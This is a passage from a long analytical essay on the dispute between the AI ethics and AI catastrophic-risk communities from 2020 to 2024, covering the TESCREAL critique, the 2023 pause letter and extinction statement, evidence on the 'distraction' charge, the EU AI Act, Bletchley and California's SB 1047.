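In December 2020, Timnit Gebru left Google after a dispute over a paper she co-wrote, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper was about large language models, which produce text by predicting likely sequences of words. It warned of their energy use, of training data too large to document properly, and of fluent text that readers would mistake for the work of a mind that understands it. Gebru and her co-authors published it at the fairness conference in March 2021.

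Her opponent in this episode was a company, not the catastrophic-risk camp, but the episode helps explain later resentment between the camps. Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics researchers suffered professionally for raising concerns, often at companies that now invest in the other camp's concerns or at least pay lip service to them. Someone in that position could easily see safety research as criticism that companies find comfortable. That suspicion of companies would be reasonable, but it is not evidence that safety researchers are insincere.

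Critics also began to attack longtermism directly. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, argued in essays from 2021 on that the doctrine could justify neglecting or harming people alive today. The concern comes from simple arithmetic. If the future could contain 10¹⁶ people, then reducing the probability of extinction by one in a million saves, in expectation,

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives,

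which is more than the present population of the world. A person who acted on nothing but this sum could accept terrible harms in exchange for a tiny reduction in risk.

The writer Ozy Brennan replied in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that few longtermists reason this way in practice. Philosophers in the movement treat such results as paradoxes and look for ways to avoid them, and people who work on AI risk mostly believe that the danger is substantial and close, not minute. Brennan also points out that ordinary concern about climate change depends on caring about people who do not exist yet. These seem to me fair answers to the charge of fanaticism, but they do not settle how to divide a limited budget between a possible disaster and a harm that is already happening.

 

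Much of the argument was about funding. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said that, other things being equal, it was more interested in AI developments that would affect more people more deeply. AI ethics advocates were objecting to priorities like this one when they complained that money, students and influence went to the other side. Brennan answers that large effective altruist funders keep a "portfolio", with some charities for people alive now and others for the future. But a grant for malaria nets does not help someone who studies biased welfare software, so the portfolio only partly answers a complaint about how money is divided within AI.

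The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist, and its charitable fund had supported work on AI risk, among other causes. Brennan says that members of the movement universally condemned his fraud. That is relevant to whether their beliefs recommend fraud, but it does not address critics' other complaint, that a few very rich donors had too much influence over which AI research took place. Bankman-Fried's importance to the movement's finances gives that complaint some support, though his crime does not prove it.

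People on the catastrophic-risk side were rarely as hostile in print. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, among others, suggested that catastrophic risks were far more important than near-term problems, a claim about priorities that is easy to hear as contempt. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, mentions a "snide remark" about AI ethics from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of safety research, in December 2020. In November 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently started working on safety at OpenAI, told an audience that the two communities "despise each other".

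Häggström, who says his sympathies are mostly with safety research, thinks that Aaronson exaggerated and that the hostility was lopsided. He had expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. One would also expect this pattern if one side had more money and attention, since the better-funded side has little reason to ask its rival to step aside. Some on the safety side wanted an alliance. In December 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that opponents of racist AI and people afraid of being killed by AI needed to get on the same side, because neither group would get what it wanted until the leading companies could control their systems.

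### The argument over eugenics

Gebru and Torres developed the criticism of longtermism into a larger theory, which they published in *First Monday* in 2024. They use the acronym TESCREAL, which they coined in 2023, for seven movements with overlapping members and ideas. Transhumanists want to enhance people with technology. Extropians and cosmists look forward to settling space and new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. The other three are effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism, a community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning.

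Gebru and Torres begin by asking why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly anything a human mind can do. They trace the values behind this goal to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their distinction between two waves of eugenics. The first tried to control who had children, and the second hoped to improve people through genetic and other technologies. Gebru and Torres argue that racism, ableism and other prejudices carried over into the second wave and remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. As a result, they say, its members build systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. They recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, for which people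 can write safety protocols.

Häggström reports Torres's view that safety researchers and accelerationists, who want faster AI development, share an intellectual tradition. On this view, the ethics camp should not trust even the safety researchers who now ask for a slowdown, because they would join the race once they thought someone had solved the control problem.

Brennan partly agrees. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen disagree about almost everything in AI policy, but both assume that AI will transform the world and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be more striking to a medieval peasant than their disagreements. A label for the shared assumptions is therefore useful to outsiders. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat everyone who holds one of these beliefs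 as if they held all of them, because many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

Häggström objects to "grievance archaeology", his term for searching for old connections with discredited ideas. He also accuses Gebru and Torres of misleadingly quoting the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had said that superior digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but Gebru and Torres left out the end of his sentence, where he said that people needed to confront bias and discrimination urgently. Häggström does grant that the heads of the leading laboratories endorse safety while racing ahead, which fits Torres's account.

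In another reply, this one from the left, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh describe the TESCREAL argument as a conspiracy theory and want a left-wing futurism instead. They were still making that case on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* uses much the same method as Gebru and Torres, tracing the critics' views to an older ideology opposed to science and progress. Both genealogies have the same weakness. An idea's history can suggest where to look for prejudice, but it doesn't settle whether people today hold that prejudice or whether AI could escape human control.

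### Whether a clash of values rules out learning

Beliefs about whose lives count are deep core beliefs. If Gebru and Torres are right that such beliefs divide the camps, the moderate-conflict hypothesis does not predict learning between them, since it requires at least one side's secondary beliefs to be at stake. The camps could then argue at moderate intensity and still learn nothing, because the obstacle would be the kind of belief in dispute rather than the intensity of the conflict.

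Baum noticed that opponents of racial bias and people concerned about future generations can start from the same principle, that all lives have equal value. They disagree when the second group also counts future lives, which can make a biased sentencing tool look minor. That difference is serious, but the shared principle is some evidence against describing the conflict as one between egalitarians and the heirs of eugenics.

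Brennan thinks the real dispute is over facts. Whatever their philosophy, people will worry about AI if they believe it might cause extinction within 30 years, and will worry more about climate change if they don't. Häggström adds that after 2020 many experts' estimates of how soon such AI might arrive fell from decades to years, so safety researchers could talk less about distant generations and more about people alive today. If longtermism were the main obstacle, this change should have brought the camps closer.

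Even if Brennan is right, the main dispute doesn't meet the hypothesis's requirement, because beliefs about how likely an AI catastrophe is belong to the policy core. Evidence is still more likely to change those beliefs than beliefs about whose lives matter.

The two sides can still learn from each other in the remaining, narrower disputes about instruments and evidence, unless distrust spreads to those as well. Torres's case suggests that it can. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause. They could reach an incompletely theorized agreement, yet Torres treats people like Yudkowsky as opponents. *Concrete Problems* escaped this distrust, if Amodei was right that both factions liked it, because readers could judge the work without first deciding whether they trusted its authors' philosophy.

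### Rating the period

The conflict changed enough around 2020 to justify separate ratings for the years before and after. The ratings exclude hostility that first appeared in 2023 or later, including the TESCREAL paper.

| Indicator | Both camps, 2014–2019 | Ethics camp, 2020–2022 | Catastrophic-risk camp, 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between positions | Moderate: shared concern for society, different priorities | Moderate: little change | Moderate: little change |
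| Perceived threat | Moderate: competition for attention and respectability | Moderate: fear of losing money, students and influence | Low: few signs that ethics research threatened its work |
| Unwillingness to compromise | Low: shared events and some shared research | Moderate: distrust of longtermist partners, but few concrete offers to refuse | Low: several proposals for joint work |
| Bad motives imputed | Low: critics alleged blind spots more than dishonesty | High: leading critics attacked the other side's values and funders | Moderate: some sneering |
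| Substantive engagement | Low: most people read only their own field | Low: critics discussed longtermist philosophy more than technical research | Low: little use of research on discrimination |
| **Overall** | **Low** | **Moderate** | **Low** |

The evidence on compromise is the weakest because there was not yet much AI legislation to bargain over. The high rating for motives depends on a few prominent writers, but a moderate rating would not change the overall result. For most of these years, then, the camps had more reason to ignore each other than to fight. By 2022 the ethics camp felt threatened enough to pay attention to the catastrophic-risk camp, though mostly to its philosophy and money. The catastrophic-risk camp still had little to fear from ethics research and little incentive to read it.

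## The pause letter, the extinction statement and the charge of distraction, 2023

ChatGPT made language models familiar to the public in late 2022, and OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Over the next three months, warnings of AI catastrophe moved from specialist circles to front pages. AI ethics advocates had been documenting harms from AI for years, and many thought the new audience was hearing about the wrong dangers.

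### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose it if companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The letter also proposed longer-term policies, including new regulatory authorities, oversight of large computing facilities, watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research.

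Much of this list would have suited the ethics camp. The letter also included questions about propaganda and lost jobs, ahead of those about nonhuman minds and loss of control. It cited both *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to support the claim that AI poses profound risks.

The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, but the paper's four writers criticised it. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied on 31 March through Gebru's organisation, the DAIR Institute (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations and pointed out that they had proposed one of them, watermarking, in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, and they blamed longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose synthetic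 media, document their training data and model architectures, and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted regulators to listen to the people AI affects most, such as gig workers and the workers who develop post-traumatic stress while filtering a system's outputs.

Gebru and her co-authors claimed that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, and named the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. This is only partly fair. The letter doesn't mention exploited workers or stolen data, but it does raise propaganda and rejects leaving decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Its signatories presented these problems mostly as future dangers, though, while Gebru and her co-authors were describing harms that had already happened.

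They too engaged selectively. The pause letter cited several technical and philosophical works on loss of control, but they did not discuss the arguments in any of them. They did respond to a footnote that listed eugenics among the technologies society had paused, objecting to the implication that eugenics was only "potentially catastrophic".

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also complained that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She said the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to it.

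The pause letter's signatories were more varied than their critics assumed. *Why They're Worried* (2023), an interview study of expert signatories, found that they did not all share the letter's existential worries. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to risks and proposed regulations, even if no moratorium followed. Ricardo Baeza-Yates knew that the famous names on it gave it "potential for public impact". The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of the size of the catastrophic-risk camp.

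### The extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton announced in early May that he was leaving Google and wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". They wrote that experts had been warning of AI's present risks for many years and that those risks deserved the attention.

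On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories at launch. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. A few signatories came from fields closer to the ethics camp, such as Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI, and Bill McKibben, who was known for his climate change campaigns.

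The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said in the press release that governments and industry were already dealing with immediate risks such as misinformation, and "need to also" confront the possibility of extinction. The statement itself left out this point because its organisers kept it short, so that people who disagreed about other issues could sign and experts with similar fears could see how many others shared them.

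The extinction statement was a worse basis for learning than the pause letter because it was so short. People could argue about whether the letter's six-month pause was long enough, or how to enforce watermarking. The statement only ranked problems, a policy-core matter, and proposed no policy instrument. Critics could accept or reject the ranking but had little to amend.

Some signatories of the extinction statement later realized they had agreed to more than they intended. The security expert Bruce Schneier explained on his blog that he had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and had paid too little attention to the word "extinction".

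*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), one of the more careful replies, appeared the next day. It pointed out that a priority has to be urgent as well as important, and compared extinction from AI with the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, which were still going on. It argued that if industry leaders really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. This is a reasonable test of sincerity for a company that expects disaster from its next model, but it has less force against someone who thinks the danger is ten years away and wants governments to start preparing.

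### Summer of editorials

*Nature* published its editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in late June. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises its argument that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. The editors also argued that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion, and they compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues.

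Price and Connelly (2023), two scholars linked to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied within a month in *Nature and the Machines*. They thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, but their more serious complaint was about risk management. Hospitals test many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one patient with a failing heart is much worse than running an unnecessary test. They argued that anyone who dismisses a possible extinction similarly needs to be extraordinarily sure, and that the journal could not have had the expertise for such certainty.

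The remark about worrying over two things misses part of the editorial's point. A reader can worry about both, but that doesn't help an ethics researcher who has lost a place on a government panel. Price seems to have seen the difficulty. In *Big bang, low bar*, a later version of the argument, Price (2024) grants that time and money are finite and that "choices need to be made". He thinks this is a reason to plan for both kinds of risk together.

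In August, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, the research director at Gebru's institute, made the distraction charge in *Scientific American*, under the title "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". Their examples of real harm included wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. They also distrusted the research behind the warnings, much of which came from corporate laboratories or academic groups with industry money. They urged policymakers to rely on independent scholarship about what automated systems do to people.

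The same month, Brauner and Chan (2023) tried to be conciliatory from the opposite side, arguing in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that belief in catastrophic risk was no reason to stop talking about present harms.

In September, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023) divided the participants into "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors". The first two correspond roughly to the catastrophic-risk and ethics camps. The warriors talk about national security and competition with China, sometimes out of real concern and sometimes because the argument is profitable. Schneier and Sanders sided with the reformers and warned against letting prophecies of apocalypse "strategically distract" from immediate concerns, but they also thought civilisation could tackle more than one problem at a time. The third faction complicates the distraction charge, because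 legislators who neglected algorithmic discrimination in 2023 could have been listening to the warriors rather than the doomsayers.

### The same demand in Brussels

People who opposed each other in the newspapers were asking the European Union for something very similar in the same months. The European Commission's draft AI Act regulated each system according to its purpose, with strict rules for uses such as hiring and policing. That left a gap for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which companies can adapt to thousands of uses. Member states had considered leaving these models out, or putting most duties on the businesses that adapt them. The European Parliament was settling its position in the spring of 2023.

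In April, the AI Now Institute and more than 50 experts and organisations, including Gebru, published a policy brief arguing that the Act should cover general-purpose models. They wanted regulation to begin while a company is developing a model, because choices about training data can cause harm in every later use. They opposed letting developers escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer, and warned that a few narrow technical tests could become a box-ticking exercise.

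The Future of Life Institute had been campaigning for the inclusion of general-purpose models since before ChatGPT. It argued that the large companies that build them should have legal duties, because a small European firm that adapts someone else's model can't inspect or fix it. Its deeper worry was that the most capable models might become dangerous in ways nobody could predict from a list of present uses.

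So AI Now's allies and the Future of Life Institute both wanted developers to have duties that began before anyone put a model to a particular use. They differed over the purpose of those duties. AI Now's allies were concerned with harms already documented and distrusted tests that companies might design for themselves, whereas the Future of Life Institute wanted evaluations that could detect dangerous capabilities. They could campaign for similar rules without resolving this difference, which was close to the incompletely theorised agreement that Stix and Maas had recommended, except that the two sides campaigned separately and never had to negotiate a text.

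Some legislators also separated the pause letter's demand from its philosophy. In April, a group of members of the European Parliament working on the Act replied with a letter of their own. They distanced themselves from the original's more alarming statements but agreed that very powerful AI needed political attention and suitable rules.

The Parliament included duties for such models in the position it adopted in June, and the final deal in December included measures that each camp wanted. All providers of general-purpose models would have to document them and publish a summary of their training content, and providers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. It is hard to prove that either campaign caused this, since ChatGPT had made the gap obvious. Still, the deal is some evidence that the camps' demands were compatible in 2023.

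### Bletchley and the people outside

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The summit focused on the risks of the most advanced models. It invited governments, companies and a limited number of researchers and civil society groups. Of the four roundtables about risks, three covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together.

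The civil society letter that called the summit a missed opportunity came out two days earlier. The Trades Union Congress and the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group coordinated it and addressed it to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Signatories also complained that big technology companies would help shape the rules. They described people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm, or whom lenders profile unfairly because of their identity or postcode, and they thought a summit on safety ought to have discussed these risks.

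The organisers had explained beforehand that they did not mean to belittle bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with them. This makes some sense, because the effects of losing control over an advanced model would cross borders, unlike those of a biased welfare office. But it works only if those other bodies act. British policy that year was to leave AI to existing regulators without new legislation, so campaigners had reason to doubt that the harms they worried about would be addressed.

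In a letter published on 25 October, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice jointly asked the United States for three policies to address "both present harms and emerging threats", including licences for AI. Encode Justice was a youth group that had begun by campaigning against algorithmic bias. The letter drew much less attention than the quarrels did.

### Taking the distraction charge apart

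The distraction charge assumes that attention and resources for addressing AI's risks are scarce, that concern about catastrophe takes some of them away from present harms, and that people are worse off now as a result. The first assumption is easy to accept, since a newspaper has one front page and a legislature has a limited number of days.

The second is much less obvious. Häggström considers the possibility that total attention to AI's effects on society is fixed, so that any attention to catastrophe is taken from present harms. But he also considers that dramatic warnings could increase the total, and that some of the new attention could go to present harms. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 100 hours a year on AI, all of it on present harms. If warnings of extinction lead it to spend 150 hours on AI, with 60 on catastrophe, present harms lose 10 hours. If it spends 200 hours,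 again with 60 on catastrophe, they gain 40. Nobody can tell from the warnings alone which will happen.

Swoboda and colleagues collected four specific mechanisms that critics had suggested in the press: that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. They then asked whether each effect had occurred, whether the talk caused it, and whether it distracted anyone.

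They concluded that the charge was largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Executives already had plenty of influence. Politicians had continued to deal with present harms, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job displacement. It would also be strange for a company to try to distract regulators by frightening them, since they might respond by regulating more.

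Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven contributors, works for the Future of Life Institute, so readers might want to check the reasoning carefully. Most of it holds up as a demand for evidence, but it is weaker as evidence of the opposite. For example, ChatGPT may have caused both the boom and the alarm, but the alarm may still have added to the boom. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be some distraction "in principle and in practice".

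The charge also had supporters outside the ethics camp. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in November 2023 that speculation about the future should not crowd out nearer challenges. Meta was not asking for tougher rules on its products. That a senior executive complained about extinction talk suggests it did not always suit technology companies, as a related charge of hype claims.

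### What headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide the best test of the second premise in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

They assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one subject: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

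Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. Participants who read them rated AI's capability to cause existential harm higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. In the first study, they also rated AI's capability to cause immediate harm 0.18 points higher. That looks like spillover, but the effect was smaller in the third study (0.12) and no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses.

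One result in the second study did fit the charge of distraction. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction this just missed the usual threshold for significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051). They rated immediate harms as 0.36 points more likely, but that result was far from significant after correction.

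The third study was meant partly to check such findings, and the fall in perceived impact did not recur. The estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, with an unadjusted *p*-value of 0.45. These two numbers imply a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or −0.18 to 0.40.

The third study therefore makes a fall as large as 0.42 unlikely, but does not rule out a small one. Throughout, respondents thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

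Ratings are an imperfect test of distraction, however, because someone can give both kinds of risk ten out of ten, whereas distraction matters when people have to choose between them. The first two studies also asked participants to rank outcomes, which is closer to a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their verdict on the ratings. They also measured reactions soon after people read a handful of headlines, so the experiments can't show what a year of such coverage would do. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

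Häggström describes a smaller experiment by Friedrich in which people who first thought about AI safety gave *more* support to measures against present problems. It had only 82 participants, so the result is suggestive at most.

Public indifference may be part of the explanation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they report that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of the researchers work for groups that want stronger AI governance, so this was an unwelcome finding about a familiar strategy. If extinction worries ordinary people so little, it is unlikely to displace their other worries about AI.

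### What happened to institutions

The main evidence about institutions is an analysis by Erich Grunewald from late 2023, which Häggström and Swoboda et al. both cite. Grunewald worked in AI governance and said he was closer to the catastrophic-risk side. He looked at five kinds of evidence and considered each weak on its own.

| Evidence | What Grunewald found | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Biden's executive order addressed bias, fraud, privacy and jobs, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, transparency and workers' rights | Nobody knows what they would have done without the warnings |
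| Google searches | Interest in most ethics advocates and organisations held steady or grew | ChatGPT increased interest in almost everything about AI |
| Twitter followers | Prominent ethics advocates gained followers at least as fast as before, and some much faster | A public quarrel attracts followers to both sides |
| Grants | The Ford and MacArthur foundations continued to fund ethics organisations | Foundations often decide months in advance |
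| Environmentalism | Alarm about climate change may have absorbed attention from other environmental problems, or may not have | Few environmentalists care only about present harms |

He also built a statistical model of the searches to try to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. A one-standard-deviation increase in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation that campaigns against biased systems, and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. For most topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The model assumed that no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe about the spring of 2023.

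The grants are better evidence, because funding is what ethics researchers feared losing. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation awarded $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million over two years to Gebru's institute. In November, ten American philanthropies announced plans to spend more than $200 million on AI's effects on the public, with an emphasis on present harms. So the charge does not hold if it means that funding for ethics organisations collapsed immediately. But they might have received more in a calmer year, or their share of all funding for AI's risks might have fallen.

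None of these studies measured how legislators spent their time, whom ministries consulted, or what funders turned down. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the questions about agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open, though it counts Hoes and Gilardi's result against a simple version of the distraction charge about individuals. Researchers could study these questions by comparing legislative committees' agendas before and after May 2023, preferably in countries where the amount of coverage of the extinction statement differed greatly.

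### The version that survives

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a version of the distraction charge that these studies mostly don't address. They are computer scientists, one of them a vice president at Google. They object to making extinction from AI a *global priority* on the level of nuclear war, though they don't want research on it to stop. They argue that a society that promotes one problem has to demote others, because governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics have limited time, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention.

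They add that rules for one danger can get in the way of rules for another. A government that restricts the open release of models to prevent an uncontrollable AI from spreading may make it harder for outsiders to examine the models and for small firms to compete with large ones. More attention to AI overall would not solve this, because the committee in the earlier example could gain 40 hours for present harms and still pass a law that makes one of them worse.

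Whether such a trade-off is worth making depends on the size of the danger, and Häggström thinks the argument should be about that. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, had dismissed existential risk as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström accepts that if she is right, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere. But if the risk is real, he thinks it is misguided to try to silence people who work on it, even if their work takes some attention from other problems. Grunewald came to a similar view of his own research. He decided that the debate about distraction was not very important, because people who agreed about the risks would have little left to argue about.

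How much weight extinction risk deserves depends heavily on its probability. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance to outcomes such as extinction. A chance of one in ten million, Price's rough upper limit for an acceptable risk, amounts to 800 expected deaths. He based that limit on the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. Richards and colleagues compare worry about rogue AI to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny.

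But even if the risk is large, a government also needs to know how much an extra hour or dollar would reduce it. Richards and colleagues think that planning for the distant future is mostly impractical. They expect several checkpoints on the way to a dangerous superintelligence, such as a fully automated economy, at which people can still intervene. Swoboda and colleagues object that a superintelligence might manipulate people well before the later checkpoints, and that people have to intervene earlier. So someone could agree with Häggström that the danger is serious and still think the next dollar would do more good in a programme against wrongful arrests.

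The dispute has thus split into two kinds of question, though most people in 2023 argued about both at once. Whether warnings of extinction reduce the money or time for present harms is a fairly narrow empirical question, and a researcher from either camp could change their mind about it without giving up a core belief. Beliefs about how likely extinction is, by contrast, belong to the policy core.

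### Rating 2023

The ratings below are based only on what people said and did in 2023, not on later replies such as Häggström's essay. Each rating is a level of conflict, so "high" in the engagement row means that people dismissed the other side's evidence.

| Indicator | Ethics camp | Catastrophic-risk camp |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between positions | Moderate: similar demands in Brussels, different priorities | Moderate: the same |
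| Perceived threat | High: leading critics thought extinction talk was blocking regulation of present harms | Moderate: fear that influential institutions would dismiss the risk |
| Unwillingness to compromise | Moderate: agreement with some of the pause letter's proposals, but objections to its whole approach | Low: a joint letter with Encode Justice and regular assurances that both concerns mattered |
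| Bad motives imputed | High: accusations of sleight of hand and of serving donors or companies | Low: critics accused of poor judgement more than bad faith |
| Substantive engagement | High conflict: prominent replies mostly dismissed the case for catastrophic risk without examining it | Moderate conflict: detailed answers to the distraction charge, little use of research on present harms |
| **Overall** | **High** | **Moderate** |

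The rating for the ethics camp is a close call. Richards and colleagues examined at length the argument that AI could cause extinction, and *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* took the extinction statement seriously enough to ask what its signatories would do if they believed it. A rater who gave these essays more weight than *Nature*'s editorial or the reply to the pause letter would lower the conflict rating for engagement, and with it the overall rating, from high to moderate. The campaign over general-purpose models would also rate lower than the public quarrel, since the two sides had similar aims and little reason to attack each other over them.

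## Common bills and common opponents, 2024 and 2025

In Brussels the two camps had campaigned for similar rules without working together. Over the next two years, American legislators introduced a series of bills that both camps could support, oppose or ignore. These choices are better evidence of where organisations stood than editorials, because endorsing a bill uses up staff time and some reputation.

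### SB 1047 and its supporters

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are organisations that help write it and campaign for it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality and corporate power.

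*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing, describes the bill as it then stood. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly ten times as many as any existing model. Before training one, a developer would have to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The state could fine a developer up to 10% of the model's development cost for a first violation. The bill also protected whistleblowers, included plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and required cloud companies and developers to publish their prices and charge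 customers fairly.

The rules on pricing gave Economic Security California Action its own reason to take part. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the group argues that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control access to cloud computing and large models, and can use this to favour some competitors over others. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but warned that if CalCompute relied on private donations, the money would probably come from the companies the state was trying to regulate. The ethics camp is usually the one to raise concerns about corporate power, but here a catastrophic-risk organisation raised one about how a public project would be funded.

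The April analysis lists 41 supporters, mostly safety research groups, student societies and start-ups, along with an ironworkers' council and the progressive group Indivisible. All nine opponents were business associations. Neither list includes the AI Now Institute, the DAIR Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League or Data & Society, four of the best-known organisations working on AI's present harms.

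Support had broadened by September, when SB 1047 was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) describes letters from the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, which helps elect progressive women. SAG-AFTRA mentioned the deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses its members had suffered, though the bill did little about either. NOW thought the disasters that experts predicted would disproportionately harm women and other vulnerable groups. Fund Her came closest to the catastrophic-risk view, warning that it will be too late for guardrails after someone builds the first "independent thinking AI". NAVA (2024), an association of voice actors, published a joint letter asking Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill on training-data transparency.

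NOW's president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that she saw SB 1047 as part of a wider effort to hold Big Tech accountable. Several of the groups also had other bills before Newsom that dealt more directly with their own concerns, and they could support SB 1047 without giving up on those bills.

### Critics from several directions

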